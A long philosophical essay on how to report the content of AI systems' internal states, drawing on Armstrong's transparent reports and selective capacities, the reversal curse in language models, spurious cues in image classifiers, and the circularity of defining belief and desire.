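David Armstrong argued in *Belief, Truth and Knowledge* (1973) that when we say a dog believes its master is at the door, we report transparently that the dog has a belief of the form *R(a, b)*. Here *a* picks out the man we call its master, *b* the thing we call the door, and *R* the relation we call "at". We aren't using "master" and "door" to give the dog's own concepts. The dog may represent the man by his smell or his footsteps, but we can leave this open and still say that the belief is true if the man is at the door.

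Armstrong thus extends transparency to the relation, whereas Quine had denied it to the attribute. This is safe only if we treat "at" as the name of a relation and replace it only with other names of that relation. If we could replace it with any expression true of the same pairs of things, the problem with unicorns and griffins would return. Armstrong therefore needs a way to tell when two names stand for the same relation, and Quine thought that nobody had a clear account of this.

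Davidson objected that transparent reports about the dog, though they don't require the speaker to give the dog's own way of picking out the tree, still imply that the dog has one, and he could not see what it would be. He seems right about the implication, but Armstrong can accept it. People rarely know exactly how a friend represents a face she recognises, and nobody concludes from this that she doesn't recognise it. Davidson needs the further claim that a dog has no way of picking out a tree, and our inability to express such a way in English doesn't establish that.

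### Reporting on the robot

To apply Armstrong's device to the robot, we start from "the robot believes that the red cup is in the left cupboard" and replace the names and the relation word in the that-clause with letters, which gives the form R(a, b). We then say separately that *a* picks out the cup, *b* the left cupboard and *R* the relation of being in. The form is the same whether the robot has a record that the cup is in the left cupboard or a goal of putting it there, so we also have to say which it has.

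The finished report says that the robot has a record of the form R(a, b), whose parts pick out this cup, this cupboard and the relation of being in. Since the red cup is Maria's, one part of the record picks out Maria's cup, although nobody has told the robot whose cup it is. Unlike quasi-beliefs and cognitive graphs, the report therefore avoids both attitude verbs and intensional sentences. It still uses a semantic notion, "picks out", so it would not satisfy someone who wanted to avoid semantic notions too.

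Anyone who makes this report assumes that the cup exists and that the state has parts, so that the part that picks out the cup could also occur in a record that the red cup is in the dishwasher. If the robot had a single, indivisible switch that meant "red cup, left cupboard", R(a, b) would be the wrong form, even if the switch did concern the cup. The parts must also play different roles, because a record that the cup is in the cupboard differs from a record that the cupboard is in the cup. Someone making the report also assumes, without explaining how, that something connects the state to this cup and not to an identical one in a shop.

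But the report doesn't require the robot to know what cups are for or what it means to own one. It also leaves open whether the robot has a mind.

### Contents that people cannot express

A dog's concepts may just be poorer than ours, but an AI system might draw distinctions that are no poorer than ours and that we still can't express. Cappelen and Dever, in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, argue that this is possible and call such contents "alien". In their main example, life expectancy is falling in a community and nobody knows why. Researchers give a data-mining system medical records, weather patterns, court rulings, traffic data and much else. The system identifies a crucial factor and points to some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent area of high pressure as instances of it. The factor might be a known disease, or it might be something that no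 human word or combination of words matches.

A transparent report can describe this content because it can use any name for a thing, however uninformative. We can say that the system has classed the birds as having a certain property, and identify that property as the one it detected in the patients. If there is such a property, the report is true and identifies which property the state concerns.

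Cappelen and Dever show how little this may give us. They imagine stipulating that "iliadic" means whatever a certain phrase from the opening of the *Iliad* means. Someone who can't read Greek gains no more from the new word than from quoting the phrase. Similarly, someone who knows the alien property only as "the one the system detected in the patients" would need the system to find out whether the next patient has it. For our word to make the property part of our own language, it would have to mean the property itself, without a hidden reference to the system. People manage something like this when they use the name of a disease that only doctors can identify. Cappelen and Dever are unsure whether anyone can defer to an AI system in this way, since deferring to someone may involve respecting them as more knowledgeable.

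They also discuss looser forms of communication, in which the two sides' contents are only similar. They suggest that, in the limiting case, it might be enough for both sides' contents to pick out the same things. A transparent report picks out the same things as the state it describes, but it need not match the state's content in any other way.

Their other example, an AI system that makes maps, is harder. Even an ordinary map has no subject and predicate. A system free to improve its own methods might adopt unfamiliar geometries and combine spatial, temporal and political relations in one scheme. Its maps might then have no parts that correspond to *a*, *b* and *R*. We could still say that a map concerns Berlin, but that leaves out what the map represents as true of Berlin.

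Even when an AI system produces English sentences, their content may be unfamiliar. Cappelen and Dever point out that the sentences of GPT-3, an early language model, might have expressed contents that have no truth conditions, such as complicated constraints on probabilities. A state with such content would have no propositional content, so a transparent report could at most list the things the state concerned.

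These arguments support only the possibility of alien content. Cappelen and Dever describe much of their paper as exploratory and don't claim to have found a system that has such content. Tracking the distinctions people draw helps a model predict human writing, so alien content seems more likely in systems that learn from raw measurements. The possibility still matters for a vocabulary of content, because we can use a transparent report to say something true about the data-mining system, whereas with an ordinary that-clause we would have to misdescribe it or say nothing.

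### What the report leaves out

Transparent reports leave out information that predicts behaviour. Once the flatmate has wrongly added that Maria's cup is in the right-hand cupboard, the robot is in Ralph's position. It has one record that places the cup on the left and another that places the same cup on the right. If Maria asks for "the red cup", it will open the left cupboard, and if she asks for "Maria's cup", it will open the right one. Someone who had only the transparent reports would know that the robot might open either cupboard, but not which one it would open for each request.

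The loss can be worse when the state concerns the robot itself. Suppose the robot is unit 7 but has no record of that, and it reads in a log that unit 7's battery is nearly flat. In a transparent report, we can correctly describe it as having a record of its own battery being nearly flat. We can give the same report of a robot that represents the battery *as its own*, but only the second robot will go and find its charger.

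If the flatmate was joking and there is no red cup, we can still use a that-clause, but we can't make a transparent report about the cup.

Language models provide a measured example of a related loss. "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" and "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is Tom Cruise" concern the same two people and the same family tie, so a report that gives only the people and the tie does not distinguish the two sentences. Someone relying on that report would expect a model that can name Cruise's mother to be able to name Pfeiffer's son as well.

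Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that this was often false. They asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 celebrities. It succeeded 79% of the time, yielding 1,573 child-parent pairs. Given the parent's name and asked for the child, it succeeded on only 33% of those pairs, even though they asked each question ten times and accepted a single correct answer. For instance, it could name Cruise's mother but not her son.

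They couldn't inspect GPT-4's training data, so they also trained versions of GPT-3 on invented facts, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". One set of 30 facts put the name first and another put the description first, with 30 paraphrases of each fact. When questions followed the same order as the training text, the largest GPT-3 model answered 50% correctly for the first set and 96.7% for the second. When the order was reversed, it scored about zero on both sets and gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one.

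The failure concerns facts that a model learned in training and stores in its weights. Berglund and colleagues note that a model such as GPT-4 can reverse a fact if it is in the prompt. The robot was told about the red cup in a message, so it could presumably say what is in the left cupboard.

More recent models do much better on real facts. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, the newest of them GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the passage preceding it. Without reasoning first, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when the question followed the order of the source, and 74% when the question reversed it. Letting the model reason before answering cut the gap from 9 points to 2.

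In multiple-choice form, reversed questions were no harder than the others. Calderon and colleagues conclude from this that the models have the association in both directions and merely fail to recall it. The result doesn't quite support that conclusion. A multiple-choice question about Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son offers "Tom Cruise" as an option, and a model could check that option by recalling who his mother is, which requires the association in only one direction.

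Well-known facts also tend to appear in training text in both orders, so a small gap doesn't show that a model trained on a fact in only one order can recall it in the other. Experiments with new facts suggest that it usually can't. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found that models given ordinary training to predict the next word scored near zero on reversal. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026), a model learned 100 invented marriages in one direction and scored zero in the other. Its score rose to nearly 50% when the training data included seemingly trivial questions such as "Who is the wife of Alice's husband?"

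Some newer language models, called diffusion models, fill in gaps anywhere in a text instead of always predicting the next word. They should have less trouble with order, but *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites recent analyses in which they fail at reversal too. So a transparent report still poorly predicts what a model will do with a fact it has encountered in only one order.

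### Mentioning words and activations

A report can restore the lost detail by mentioning the words that a state responds to. The report on the robot could add that one record guides its search when a request contains the words "red cup", and the other when a request contains the words "Maria's cup". This addition is extensional because we can refer to the same words in another way, such as "the second and third words of the flatmate's message", without making the report false. A description of activations could also restore this detail by saying which pattern of numbers occurs after which request.

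This addition lets us again predict which cupboard the robot will open. We can likewise say that a state in a model becomes active after the words "Tom Cruise's mother" but not after the words "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son".

Quine suggested replacing "believes that there are unicorns" with "believes-true 'There are unicorns'", which relates the believer to a sentence instead of a proposition. The believer needn't understand the sentence, so a mouse that fears a cat would fear-true an English sentence. Quine thought this was unnatural but not therefore wrong. He was less happy about having to specify the sentence's language. This was necessary because the same string of letters could mean different things in two languages, but he didn't think it was clear what counts as one language.

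This worry has less force for the robot. The mouse's sentence is only a device used by the person describing the mouse, but "red cup" is part of the robot's input and affects what the robot does. We can describe this effect without saying what language the words belong to.

However, we can also describe the robot's words and activations without saying what the words mean. An identical robot in another kitchen could receive the same typed message about a different red cup. The words and activations could match in every detail, although the two records concern different cups. Adding a description of them to a transparent report therefore describes the carrier of the content, and only the transparent report itself is about a cup.

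A list of words also has no natural end. The robot would probably open the left cupboard if someone asked for "the crimson mug" or "die rote Tasse". We could add these to the list, but the list gives us no reason to expect the next paraphrase to work. The obvious explanation for why they all work is that they are all ways of asking for the red cup as a red cup, and this explanation uses the notion of content that the list was supposed to replace.

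Someone might reply that the transparent report lacked only a description of the carrier. Fodor held roughly this view in his later work. He thought that two representations of one thing can differ merely as symbols, and that the rest of their content comes from what they refer to. On this view, a transparent report of what a state refers to, together with a description that identifies the symbol, leaves nothing out. This works fairly well for a single robot. It helps less in comparing two robots with different weights, which might both represent the cup as red and not as Maria's but share no pattern of activation.

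The reversal curse raises a further difficulty, because a difference between carriers may not be a difference in content. Coda-Forno and colleagues trained models that could reverse facts, but only when the training sometimes made a model predict the name that the reversed question would ask for. They then compared the activations for a fact with those for its reverse. The two were far apart, though they should have been closely linked if the model stored one fact that it could retrieve in either direction. In a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters, a probe (a small model trained to read information off another model's activations) could not distinguish the step from a fact to its reverse from the step to an unrelated fact. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models probably store two separate entries, but their models were small, and they admit that their probe would have missed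 a nonlinear link.

Even if there are two entries, they may have the same content. The robot with the two cups lacks a piece of information. Once someone tells it that the red cup is Maria's, it has a reason to treat requests for "the red cup" and "Maria's cup" as requests for the same cup. A model that can't name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son doesn't seem to lack anything comparable, because only telling it the same fact again in the other order would help. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) supports this reading with experiments that trace the failure to the order of words in training rather than to a failure to understand that relations have inverses.

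Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, conjecture instead that models fail to reverse facts because they form one representation of a person when they read her name and another when they predict it, and don't connect the two. To test whether names were the obstacle, they replaced each name with a single fixed representation of the person. Ordinary models then learned to reverse facts well, scoring between 0.81 and 0.98 on a scale where 1 means the right answer always came first.

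If Wang and Sun are right, the model resembles Ralph in having two representations of Mary Lee Pfeiffer and nothing that identifies them as representations of the same woman. The failure could then be a difference in content after all. A complete list of the model's activations would contain both patterns whichever diagnosis was correct, so choosing between the diagnoses would also require knowing what makes each pattern a representation of her.

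## Concepts as selective capacities

When Armstrong reports that a dog's belief has the form R(a, b), he assumes that one part of the belief picks out the master and another the door. He tries to explain what this picking out consists in in *Propositions* and *Concepts and Ideas*, the fourth and fifth chapters of *Belief, Truth and Knowledge* (1973). He was writing about people and animals, but he ultimately explains it as a capacity to respond to things of one kind and not to others, which a machine might also have.

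### Maps, Ideas and concepts

If nine men believe that the earth is flat, there are nine belief-states but only one proposition that they all believe. Armstrong argues that each state must have an inner complexity that corresponds to the complexity of the proposition, just as the robot's record needed separate parts for the cup and the cupboard.

Armstrong compares a belief-state to a map. A map represents Perth as west of Sydney by having a mark labelled "Perth" to the left of a mark labelled "Sydney". A belief-state likewise contains elements that stand for things, and the relations between the elements stand for relations between the things. An element may contain further elements, but a human mind is finite, so this nesting must end in elements whose own parts don't represent anything.

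Frank Ramsey had already described belief as a map "by which we steer". Godfrey-Smith points out in *Materialism, Then and Now* that Armstrong moved away from his own earlier theory when he took up this idea. In 1968 Armstrong had defined a mental state mainly by the behaviour it is apt to bring about, which doesn't work well for beliefs. Two people who believe that Baltimore is in Maryland may act completely differently, depending on what they want and what else they believe. A map isn't tied to any particular behaviour. The robot can use its record that the red cup is in the left cupboard to find the cup, or to avoid knocking it over while looking for a plate.

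A paper map represents Perth because people can read the label and know that left means west, but nobody reads a belief-state. If Armstrong put a reader inside the head, he would have to explain how that reader understood the marks, and his account would be circular. He therefore needs something other than a reader to give the elements of a belief-state their interpretation.

He calls the elements "Ideas" and defines a concept as the capacity to have Ideas of a certain sort. An Idea belongs to a particular state at a particular time, but a concept can go unused. The robot's record about the red cup contains an Idea of red. If the robot later has no records about anything red, it can still have the concept of red, because it could form such records again.

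Complex concepts consist of simpler ones. The concept of a red cup contains the concepts of red and of a cup, and the latter can presumably be broken down further into a shape and a use. This explains how a system can represent things that don't exist. Even if there never was a red cup, the robot's record has a content, because the robot can combine an Idea of red with an Idea of a cup, and red things and cups both exist. A simple concept can't get its content this way because it has no parts.

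### Selective capacities in place of aboutness

Armstrong proposes that a simple concept is a selective capacity towards things of a certain kind, which is the capacity to act towards them differently from all other things because they are of that kind. If red is a simple concept, a creature has it when red things can, by being red, affect what the creature does in a way that other things don't. This defines simple concepts in terms of things, their properties, and causes and effects, without using the notions of belief or meaning.

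Brentano thought that being about something distinguishes mental phenomena from physical ones, and many philosophers took him to mean that nobody could explain this aboutness in physical terms. Armstrong tries to explain it in stages. A belief gets its content from its Ideas and their arrangement. A complex Idea gets its content from simple Ideas, and a simple Idea gets its content from a capacity that consists in causal relations between things and behaviour. The account is reductive in form, because if every stage works, no aboutness is left unexplained.

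Even a simple machine can have a selective capacity. A machine that sorts apples treats large apples differently from small ones because they are large, but few people would credit it with beliefs about apples. Armstrong uses such a machine to distinguish two orders of capacity. The machine has to react at once to the apple in front of it, and when the apple has gone by, the machine retains nothing it could use. A creature that notices a large apple can walk past and come back for it in the evening, or never come back. The apple has put the creature into a new state, which is itself a capacity to act selectively towards the apple. The creature thus has a second-order capacity, a capacity to acquire capacities.

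The second order matters because only a state that lasts and that the creature can use in various ways resembles a piece of a map. Fodor objected more generally that no ability to sort things is enough for having a concept, and this objection would apply to both orders.

Armstrong had drawn a similar contrast in 1968, in passages that Godfrey-Smith discusses. He held that a baby that can see the difference between a green block and a blue one can treat them differently "if it should want to". He compared this to acquiring a key, which enables someone to open a door even if they then ignore it. In both books he relies on what the creature wants, so an opponent can object that he explains content in terms of desire, which also has content.

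A concept is a capacity, so we may not be able to detect it by watching a creature in ordinary life. A discrimination experiment gives the creature a reason to use the capacity. An experimenter might hide food under a green block, never under a blue one, and change the blocks' positions between trials. If the animal learns to go straight to the green block, it can tell the two apart. If it doesn't, it may be unable to tell them apart or may not be hungry.

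Success can also be misleading, since an animal that sees only shades of grey could learn to choose the lighter block. The experimenter therefore has to match the blocks in brightness, size and smell before the animal's choice can show that it selects the block because it is green.

### False beliefs and repeatable circumstances

Armstrong's account, like Dretske's, must allow for error. A white cup looks red under a red lamp, and a creature that sees it may go into the same state that red cups usually produce. If the state meant "whatever produces this state", it would mean something like "red, or white under a red lamp", so the creature would be right about the white cup.

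Armstrong's answer depends on the difference between having a capacity and exercising it successfully. A good archer, for example, sometimes misses. A creature has the simple concept of red only if, in some repeatable kind of circumstances, red things cause its selective response because they are red. In other circumstances, the creature may form a false belief, which is a state with the same element, and therefore the same content, formed when nothing red is there. Requiring the circumstances to be repeatable excludes flukes. A cat that once fled from a red cup because the cup fell off a shelf has shown no capacity to select red things.

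Specifying which circumstances count is harder. Armstrong can't choose the ones in which the creature gets things right, because "right" already presupposes that its states have content. He could specify daylight in physical terms, but red lamplight is repeatable too. He might reply that a white cup and a red one affect the creature in the same way under the lamp, so the red cup's redness makes no difference to the creature there, though it does in daylight. This reply is reasonable, but the red cup in daylight and the white cup under the lamp both send reddish light to the creature's eye, so someone could still say that the state is about the light and was true both times.

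### Properties that always occur together

Armstrong also considers properties that always occur together. Suppose that every animal with a heart had lungs, and vice versa. (In fact, most fish have hearts but no lungs.) A creature that acted differently towards animals with hearts would then also act differently towards animals with lungs. No experiment on existing animals could separate the two properties, so it seems we couldn't use the theory to determine which concept the creature has.

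He replies that the content depends on which property causes the response. If the creature responds to an animal because of its heartbeat, then it has a selective capacity towards things with hearts. The lungs are always present but do not cause the response. The claim also implies that the creature would respond to a heart that a surgeon kept beating without any lungs, so it is not only about the animals the creature has responded to.

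The reply also partly answers Quine's complaint that nobody had a clear account of when two expressions stand for the same attribute. "Has a heart" and "has lungs" stand for different attributes if one attribute can have effects that the other doesn't. The reply helps less with the galvanometer's current and voltage, because a law connects them and both seem to be part of the cause.

A machine learning experiment in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro and colleagues, 2016) shows the problem in practice. The researchers deliberately trained a bad image classifier to tell wolves from huskies, to see whether people would notice. They used only 20 training photographs, picked so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier labelled the animal "wolf" when there was snow, or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the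 animal's colour, position or pose.

The researchers showed ten of the classifier's answers to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight answers were correct, and the two mistakes were on pictures of a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. Ten of the students trusted the classifier, and only 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. The students then saw an explanation of each answer that highlighted the parts of the picture that had supposedly mattered. Afterwards, 25 mentioned the background and only three still trusted the classifier.

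If an output's content is the property that causes it, the output "wolf" is not about wolves, even though the researchers chose that label. A wolf without snow didn't produce it, and a husky with snow did. The output is not clearly about snow either. A light patch at the bottom of the image was apparently enough, so a husky on white sand might well have been labeled a wolf. Saying that the classifier detects snow may therefore overstate its content, much as "bone" did for Stich's dog.

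*LIMEtree* (2020) raises doubts about the explanations. They come from LIME, a method that covers parts of a picture and checks how the classifier's answer changes. When *LIMEtree*'s experiments covered patches of snow with their own average colour, the resulting off-white mosaic still looked like snow, so covering snow this way may have little effect on a classifier even if it responds to snow. The explanations also changed with the colour of the covering, which makes it doubtful that they showed snow to be important in the husky picture. The evidence from the 60 photographs doesn't depend on the explanations, but it leaves open whether the cause was snow or just paleness.

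In larger systems, the property that causes a system's output can be one that people can't see. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, studied the traces that cameras and image compression leave in photographs. In a large collection of captioned pictures, for example, photographs of football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land. To test whether such correlations matter, they created some by randomly assigning one of 22 ways of compressing an image to each class in a standard training set. They then varied how often the images in a class received that class's compression.

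The more strongly compression correlated with class in the training images, the more the trained networks relied on it. With strong correlations, a network did worse on ordinary test images but better on test images where each class had the same compression as in training. So the network was using compression as well as image content to classify pictures.

This is a problem for Armstrong's reply, which works best when a single property causes the output. If all the images have the same compression, the network still tells swans from other things because of how swans look. By Armstrong's test, it has a selective capacity towards pictures of swans in those circumstances, and an unusual compression merely causes it to make errors. But if we keep the picture the same and vary the compression, which is just as repeatable, the network also has a selective capacity towards ways of compressing a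 file. The causal facts alone don't seem to favour saying that the network's "swan" output is about swans and that compression interferes with it, though most people would say this and may well be right.

Inferring the cause from mistakes is also risky. CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image, does worse when animals appear against unusual backgrounds, which suggests that it relies on the background. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) checked this by blocking the model's access to one region of an image at a time. CLIP had correctly identified a water ouzel, a kind of bird, mainly from the water in the picture, but in another picture it had mistaken a jaguar for a cheetah while attending to the animal itself.

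In a benchmark that sorts pictures by whether their backgrounds are easy or hard, CLIP got 32.1% of the easy pictures and 46.6% of the hard ones wrong. But Agarwal and colleagues attributed almost the same proportion to the background in both groups, 6.23% for easy and 7.26% for hard. Most mistakes came from confusing similar animals. If Agarwal and colleagues are right, backgrounds explain little of the gap between easy and hard pictures, and someone who looked only at CLIP's scores would have misjudged what it selects.

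### An image classifier

The wolf classifier has only a first-order capacity. It gives a label as soon as it gets a picture, like the apple-sorting machine, and it can't store what it has detected or use it for anything else. It selects pictures with a light area at the bottom.

A system has a second-order capacity only if it can itself use a state in more than one way. An image network doesn't meet this requirement, although its activations often carry information that its label doesn't reveal. Stojnić and colleagues trained probes that could identify from a network's activations how a picture had been compressed, with an accuracy well above chance. The probes let the researchers use this information, but the network itself can use it only to arrive at a label.

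A better classifier may still have only first-order capacities, but it will select something closer to what its labels suggest. CLIP is an intermediate case. *From What to How* (2025) reports that CLIP resists misleading correlations better than simpler classifiers do, but has more trouble with ambiguous words, such as "crane", which can mean a bird or a machine. If a state in the model responded to both, it would be more accurate to say that the model had a capacity towards two kinds of thing than that it selected "cranes", because the birds and the machines have little in common except the word. The model would have learned to treat them alike because people use one word for both.

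Models that answer questions about images show why it matters that Armstrong asks only for some repeatable circumstances. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 124 cases in which a feature of an image misleads such models. For example, an umbrella in a sunny street may lead a model to answer that it is raining. They checked each case with artificial images, ten with the feature and ten without, and kept it only if at least one of three models did at least 30 percentage points worse with the feature. The best of the 15 models they tested correctly answered 51.45% of the questions about the misleading images and 82% of a sample of ordinary questions.

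These models do much better when the misleading feature is absent, which suggests that "it is raining" doesn't mean "there is an umbrella" for them. In some repeatable circumstances, something other than umbrellas determines their answer. If that something is rain, Armstrong can say that the model has the concept of rain and that the umbrella causes a false answer. The wolf classifier seems different, since no reported test revealed circumstances in which the animal determined the answer. The models' low scores are also weak evidence of how often models make such mistakes, because Yang and colleagues began with questions that GPT-4o had got wrong.

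### A text-only language model

Unlike the apple-sorting machine, a language model that processes only text can use information when a task requires it and ignore it otherwise. Suppose a user mentions that a guest is allergic to nuts and then asks about wine. The model can answer the question without bringing up nuts and, ten messages later, leave the walnuts out of a salad. This ability looks like a second-order capacity, although its use depends on the user's requests, while in Armstrong's account it depends on the creature's wishes.

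There is some evidence that models have internal states that would fit this description. Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues argued in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) that language models have something that functions like a "global workspace". In theories of the brain, this is a small set of representations that a person can report, reason with and use flexibly, while most processing remains automatic. To find it, they measured how each activation affects the model's later outputs, averaged over many contexts. Bownds (2026) explains in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* that this identifies the concepts the model is "poised to verbalize". In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, a commentary on the paper, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) place the reportable states in a band of the model's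 intermediate layers.

If this is right, one model can have both orders of capacity. Its automatic processing resembles the apple-sorting machine, at least where it affects only the next word, and the states in the workspace resemble the creature's memory of the apple. Global workspace theories are theories of consciousness, but Armstrong's second order requires neither consciousness nor the ability to report the state. A dog can remember where it buried a bone without being able to report it. A method that looks for what a model is about to say could therefore miss some states that Armstrong would count.

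It is harder to determine what the model selects, because it only ever encounters text. We could run a discrimination experiment by changing the message about the guest in one respect at a time. If the model leaves out the walnuts whether the message mentions "nuts", "Nüsse" or "the things squirrels bury", then it selects something more general than a string of letters. This result would not settle whether the model selects nuts or only a large family of expressions for them.

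### The robot and the two cups

The household robot runs on a language model, but it also has an arm and presumably a camera. To pick the red cup from several in a cupboard, the robot needs only a first-order capacity, since the cup is in front of it and it can react at once. In the hour before, it used a second-order capacity. The flatmate's message put the robot into a state that it could use when he asked for the cup, or leave unused if he never did.

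The robot had only read about the cup, so no red cup caused that state. The theory therefore has to explain how the record can contain an Idea of red. The record can contain one if the word "red" produces the same element that red things produce when the robot sees them, or if the robot reliably connects the two elements. Otherwise the message would not help the robot choose a cup. The robot's success in fetching the red cup is therefore some evidence that one of these conditions holds, and the evidence is stronger if the robot can also fetch a red towel and a red book.

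Redness and Maria's ownership always go together among the cups in this kitchen, just as hearts and lungs did among the imaginary animals. According to Armstrong's reply, the robot selects the cup because it is red. If Maria gave the cup to her flatmate, the robot would still fetch it when he asked for the red cup. If someone painted it green, the robot would probably come back with nothing. We can therefore explain why "the red cup is in the left cupboard" gives the content of the robot's record and "Maria's cup is in the left cupboard" doesn't. Only the first clause mentions a property that guides the robot's selection.

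This explains the difference between the two clauses, which neither the neutral vocabularies nor the transparent report did. The explanation is still intensional, since the robot picked the cup because it was red and not because it was Maria's, but it is only mildly so, as statements of natural law are.

The theory doesn't explain as easily why the record is about this particular cup, because a selective capacity towards red cups also covers an identical cup in a shop. Armstrong could add that the record also contains an Idea of a place, and that Maria's kitchen has only one red cup, but this explanation would fail if the kitchen had two.

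Ownership is harder to explain. When the flatmate wrongly says that Maria's cup is in the right-hand cupboard, the robot forms a record that involves belonging to Maria. But things that belong to Maria don't look alike, and no camera could pick them out. Armstrong could treat ownership as a complex concept built from simpler ones, such as who uses a thing and who gets angry when it disappears. Each of these would have to lead back to something the robot can select, which would be difficult for "angry". Alternatively, he could say that the robot selects the sentences in which people talk about ownership. Its concept of ownership would then rest on text, just as it does in a language model with no camera or arm, even though its concept of red would rest on red things.

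## The circle between belief and purpose

Armstrong relies on what a creature wants, which is a problem if desire can't be defined without mentioning belief. According to a familiar objection, neither can be defined without the other.

### From belief to desire and back

Philosophers first raised this objection against behaviourism, the view that statements about the mind mean the same as statements about behaviour. The usual example is rain. Suppose that believing it will rain is just being disposed to take an umbrella. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) imagines a man called Gene who believes it will rain but has no such disposition, because he enjoys singing in the rain. The argument then runs as follows:

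1. A belief leads to a particular action only together with a desire. Someone who believes it will rain takes an umbrella only if he wants to stay dry.
2. A definition of belief in terms of behaviour therefore has to mention desire.
3. A desire leads to a particular action only together with a belief. Someone who wants to stay dry takes an umbrella only if he believes that it may rain and that an umbrella will help.
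4. A definition of desire in terms of behaviour therefore has to mention belief.
5. So each definition presupposes the other, and neither explains anything in terms of behaviour alone.

People sometimes overlook the third premise, but it is needed because wanting something is not just being disposed to do whatever leads to it. A person may not know what leads to the thing he wants, a point that Block, in *Troubles with Functionalism*, credits to Chisholm, among others. Bealer quotes a version about money, in which the desire for it produces money-making acts only in someone who believes that those acts will pay.

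The umbrella example comes from later retellings. In *Perceiving* (1957), Chisholm used expectation, because he thought it was the attitude most likely to be definable in terms of behaviour. In his example, Jones expects to meet his aunt at the railway station within twenty-five minutes. A behaviourist might say that Jones is in a bodily state that meeting her would fulfil, or that failing to meet her would disrupt, and then explain "fulfil" and "disrupt" through reinforcement and surprise.

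But Jones might meet his aunt and take her for someone else, and then his state would not be fulfilled. So the definition has to add that he takes her to be his aunt. He might also be at the railway station but think it is the bus terminal, and then meeting her there could surprise him, so the definition also needs a clause about where he believes he is. If he doesn't much care about his aunt, he may feel nothing either way unless he is looking for her. Each repair adds another term like "takes", "believes" or "is looking for", which the definition was supposed to eliminate.

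Chisholm raised a similar difficulty for R. B. Braithwaite, who had suggested that someone believes a proposition if he acts in a way that would tend to fulfil his wishes if the proposition were true. Some people have rightly believed that the water below Niagara Falls is deep and wished to survive a trip over the falls, but acted in a way that did not fulfil that wish. Even if Braithwaite could explain such cases, he would still need to explain what wishing is.

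Schlosser argues in *Why Behaviorism and Anti-Representationalism Are Untenable* that belief, by its nature, combines with desire to produce action. A definition of belief that left out desire would therefore be wrong even if nobody could find a counterexample, so listing all the exceptions would not save behaviourism.

Chisholm's own conclusion was more cautious than the numbered argument. He allowed that reinforcement might be enough to define the simple expectations of infants and animals, and that someone might one day build the other attitudes out of these. He also pointed out that some talk of knowledge is easy to eliminate. We can replace "The cash register knows that 7 and 5 are 12" with a sentence about which keys we press and what appears on the slip. The household robot seems to fall between the cash register and Jones.

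### Soldiers and armies

Selective capacities are capacities to *act*, and not every difference in how things respond is a difference in how they act. A black stone gets hotter in the sun than a white one, but neither stone is acting. Armstrong has in mind reaching for things, avoiding them and coming back for them, which are all actions with a purpose. If purpose presupposes belief, his account is circular in the same way as the behaviourists'.

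Experimental psychologists have faced this problem in practice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they typically keep their rats below normal body weight so that they can assume the rats are hungry and want the food. An explanation that mentions only stimuli and responses leaves out the desire that the experimenters deliberately produced.

Armstrong accepts that belief and purpose depend on each other. In *Belief, Truth and Knowledge* he calls them "package-deal" concepts and compares them to the concepts of a soldier and an army. A soldier is a member of an army, and an army is made up of soldiers, so nobody can explain either without the other. But nobody concludes from this that an army is anything more than people and what they do. Without using either word, a patient writer could describe how certain people train, obey orders and fight, and then say which of them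 are the soldiers and which group is the army. Armstrong thinks belief and purpose can likewise be reduced together, although neither can be reduced alone.

The comparison shows that two concepts can depend on each other and still be reducible, so the numbered argument doesn't establish that reduction is impossible. To show that belief and purpose are in fact reducible, Armstrong still needs to describe the whole arrangement without using either concept.

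Robert Stalnaker, whom Goldstein and Levinstein quote, defines desire and belief in terms of each other. To desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if it and one's other beliefs were true. These definitions summarize well how belief and desire fit together, but someone who understood neither word would learn little from them.

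### Defining several terms at once

In *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, Lewis (1972) described a method for getting out of such circles and illustrated it with a detective story. In the drawing room of a country house, a detective announces that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body. Y set a time bomb in the attic, X met Z in the billiard room and gave him the lead pipe, and so on. The listeners have never heard these names, but they understand all the other words, so they gather from the story that X, Y and Z are whoever did these things.

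The detective could have left out the names and begun, "There are three people such that...". Such a sentence, which replaces each new term with "there is" and a variable, is called a Ramsey sentence, after Frank Ramsey. If the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, in that order, and of no other three people, then X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard. The parts about X and Z mention each other, but the circle is not vicious because the listeners can check the whole story against different trios without first knowing who X, Y or Z is.

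Lewis treats everyday psychology as a story of this kind. We collect the platitudes about how mental states relate to sensory stimuli, bodily movements and each other, then replace each word for a mental state with a variable. "Belief" refers to whatever plays the part of belief in the resulting sentence, and likewise for "desire". Lewis hypothesizes that these words mean what they would have meant if someone had introduced them as a theory, though he doesn't suppose that anyone did. He admits that he hasn't tested this hypothesis.

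The method changes what Chisholm's example shows. It assigns a variable to each of "expects", "takes to be", "looks for" and "believes", and every repair to the definition of Jones's expectation adds a clause to the story. The clauses can share variables freely, provided that enough of them also mention stimuli and movements.

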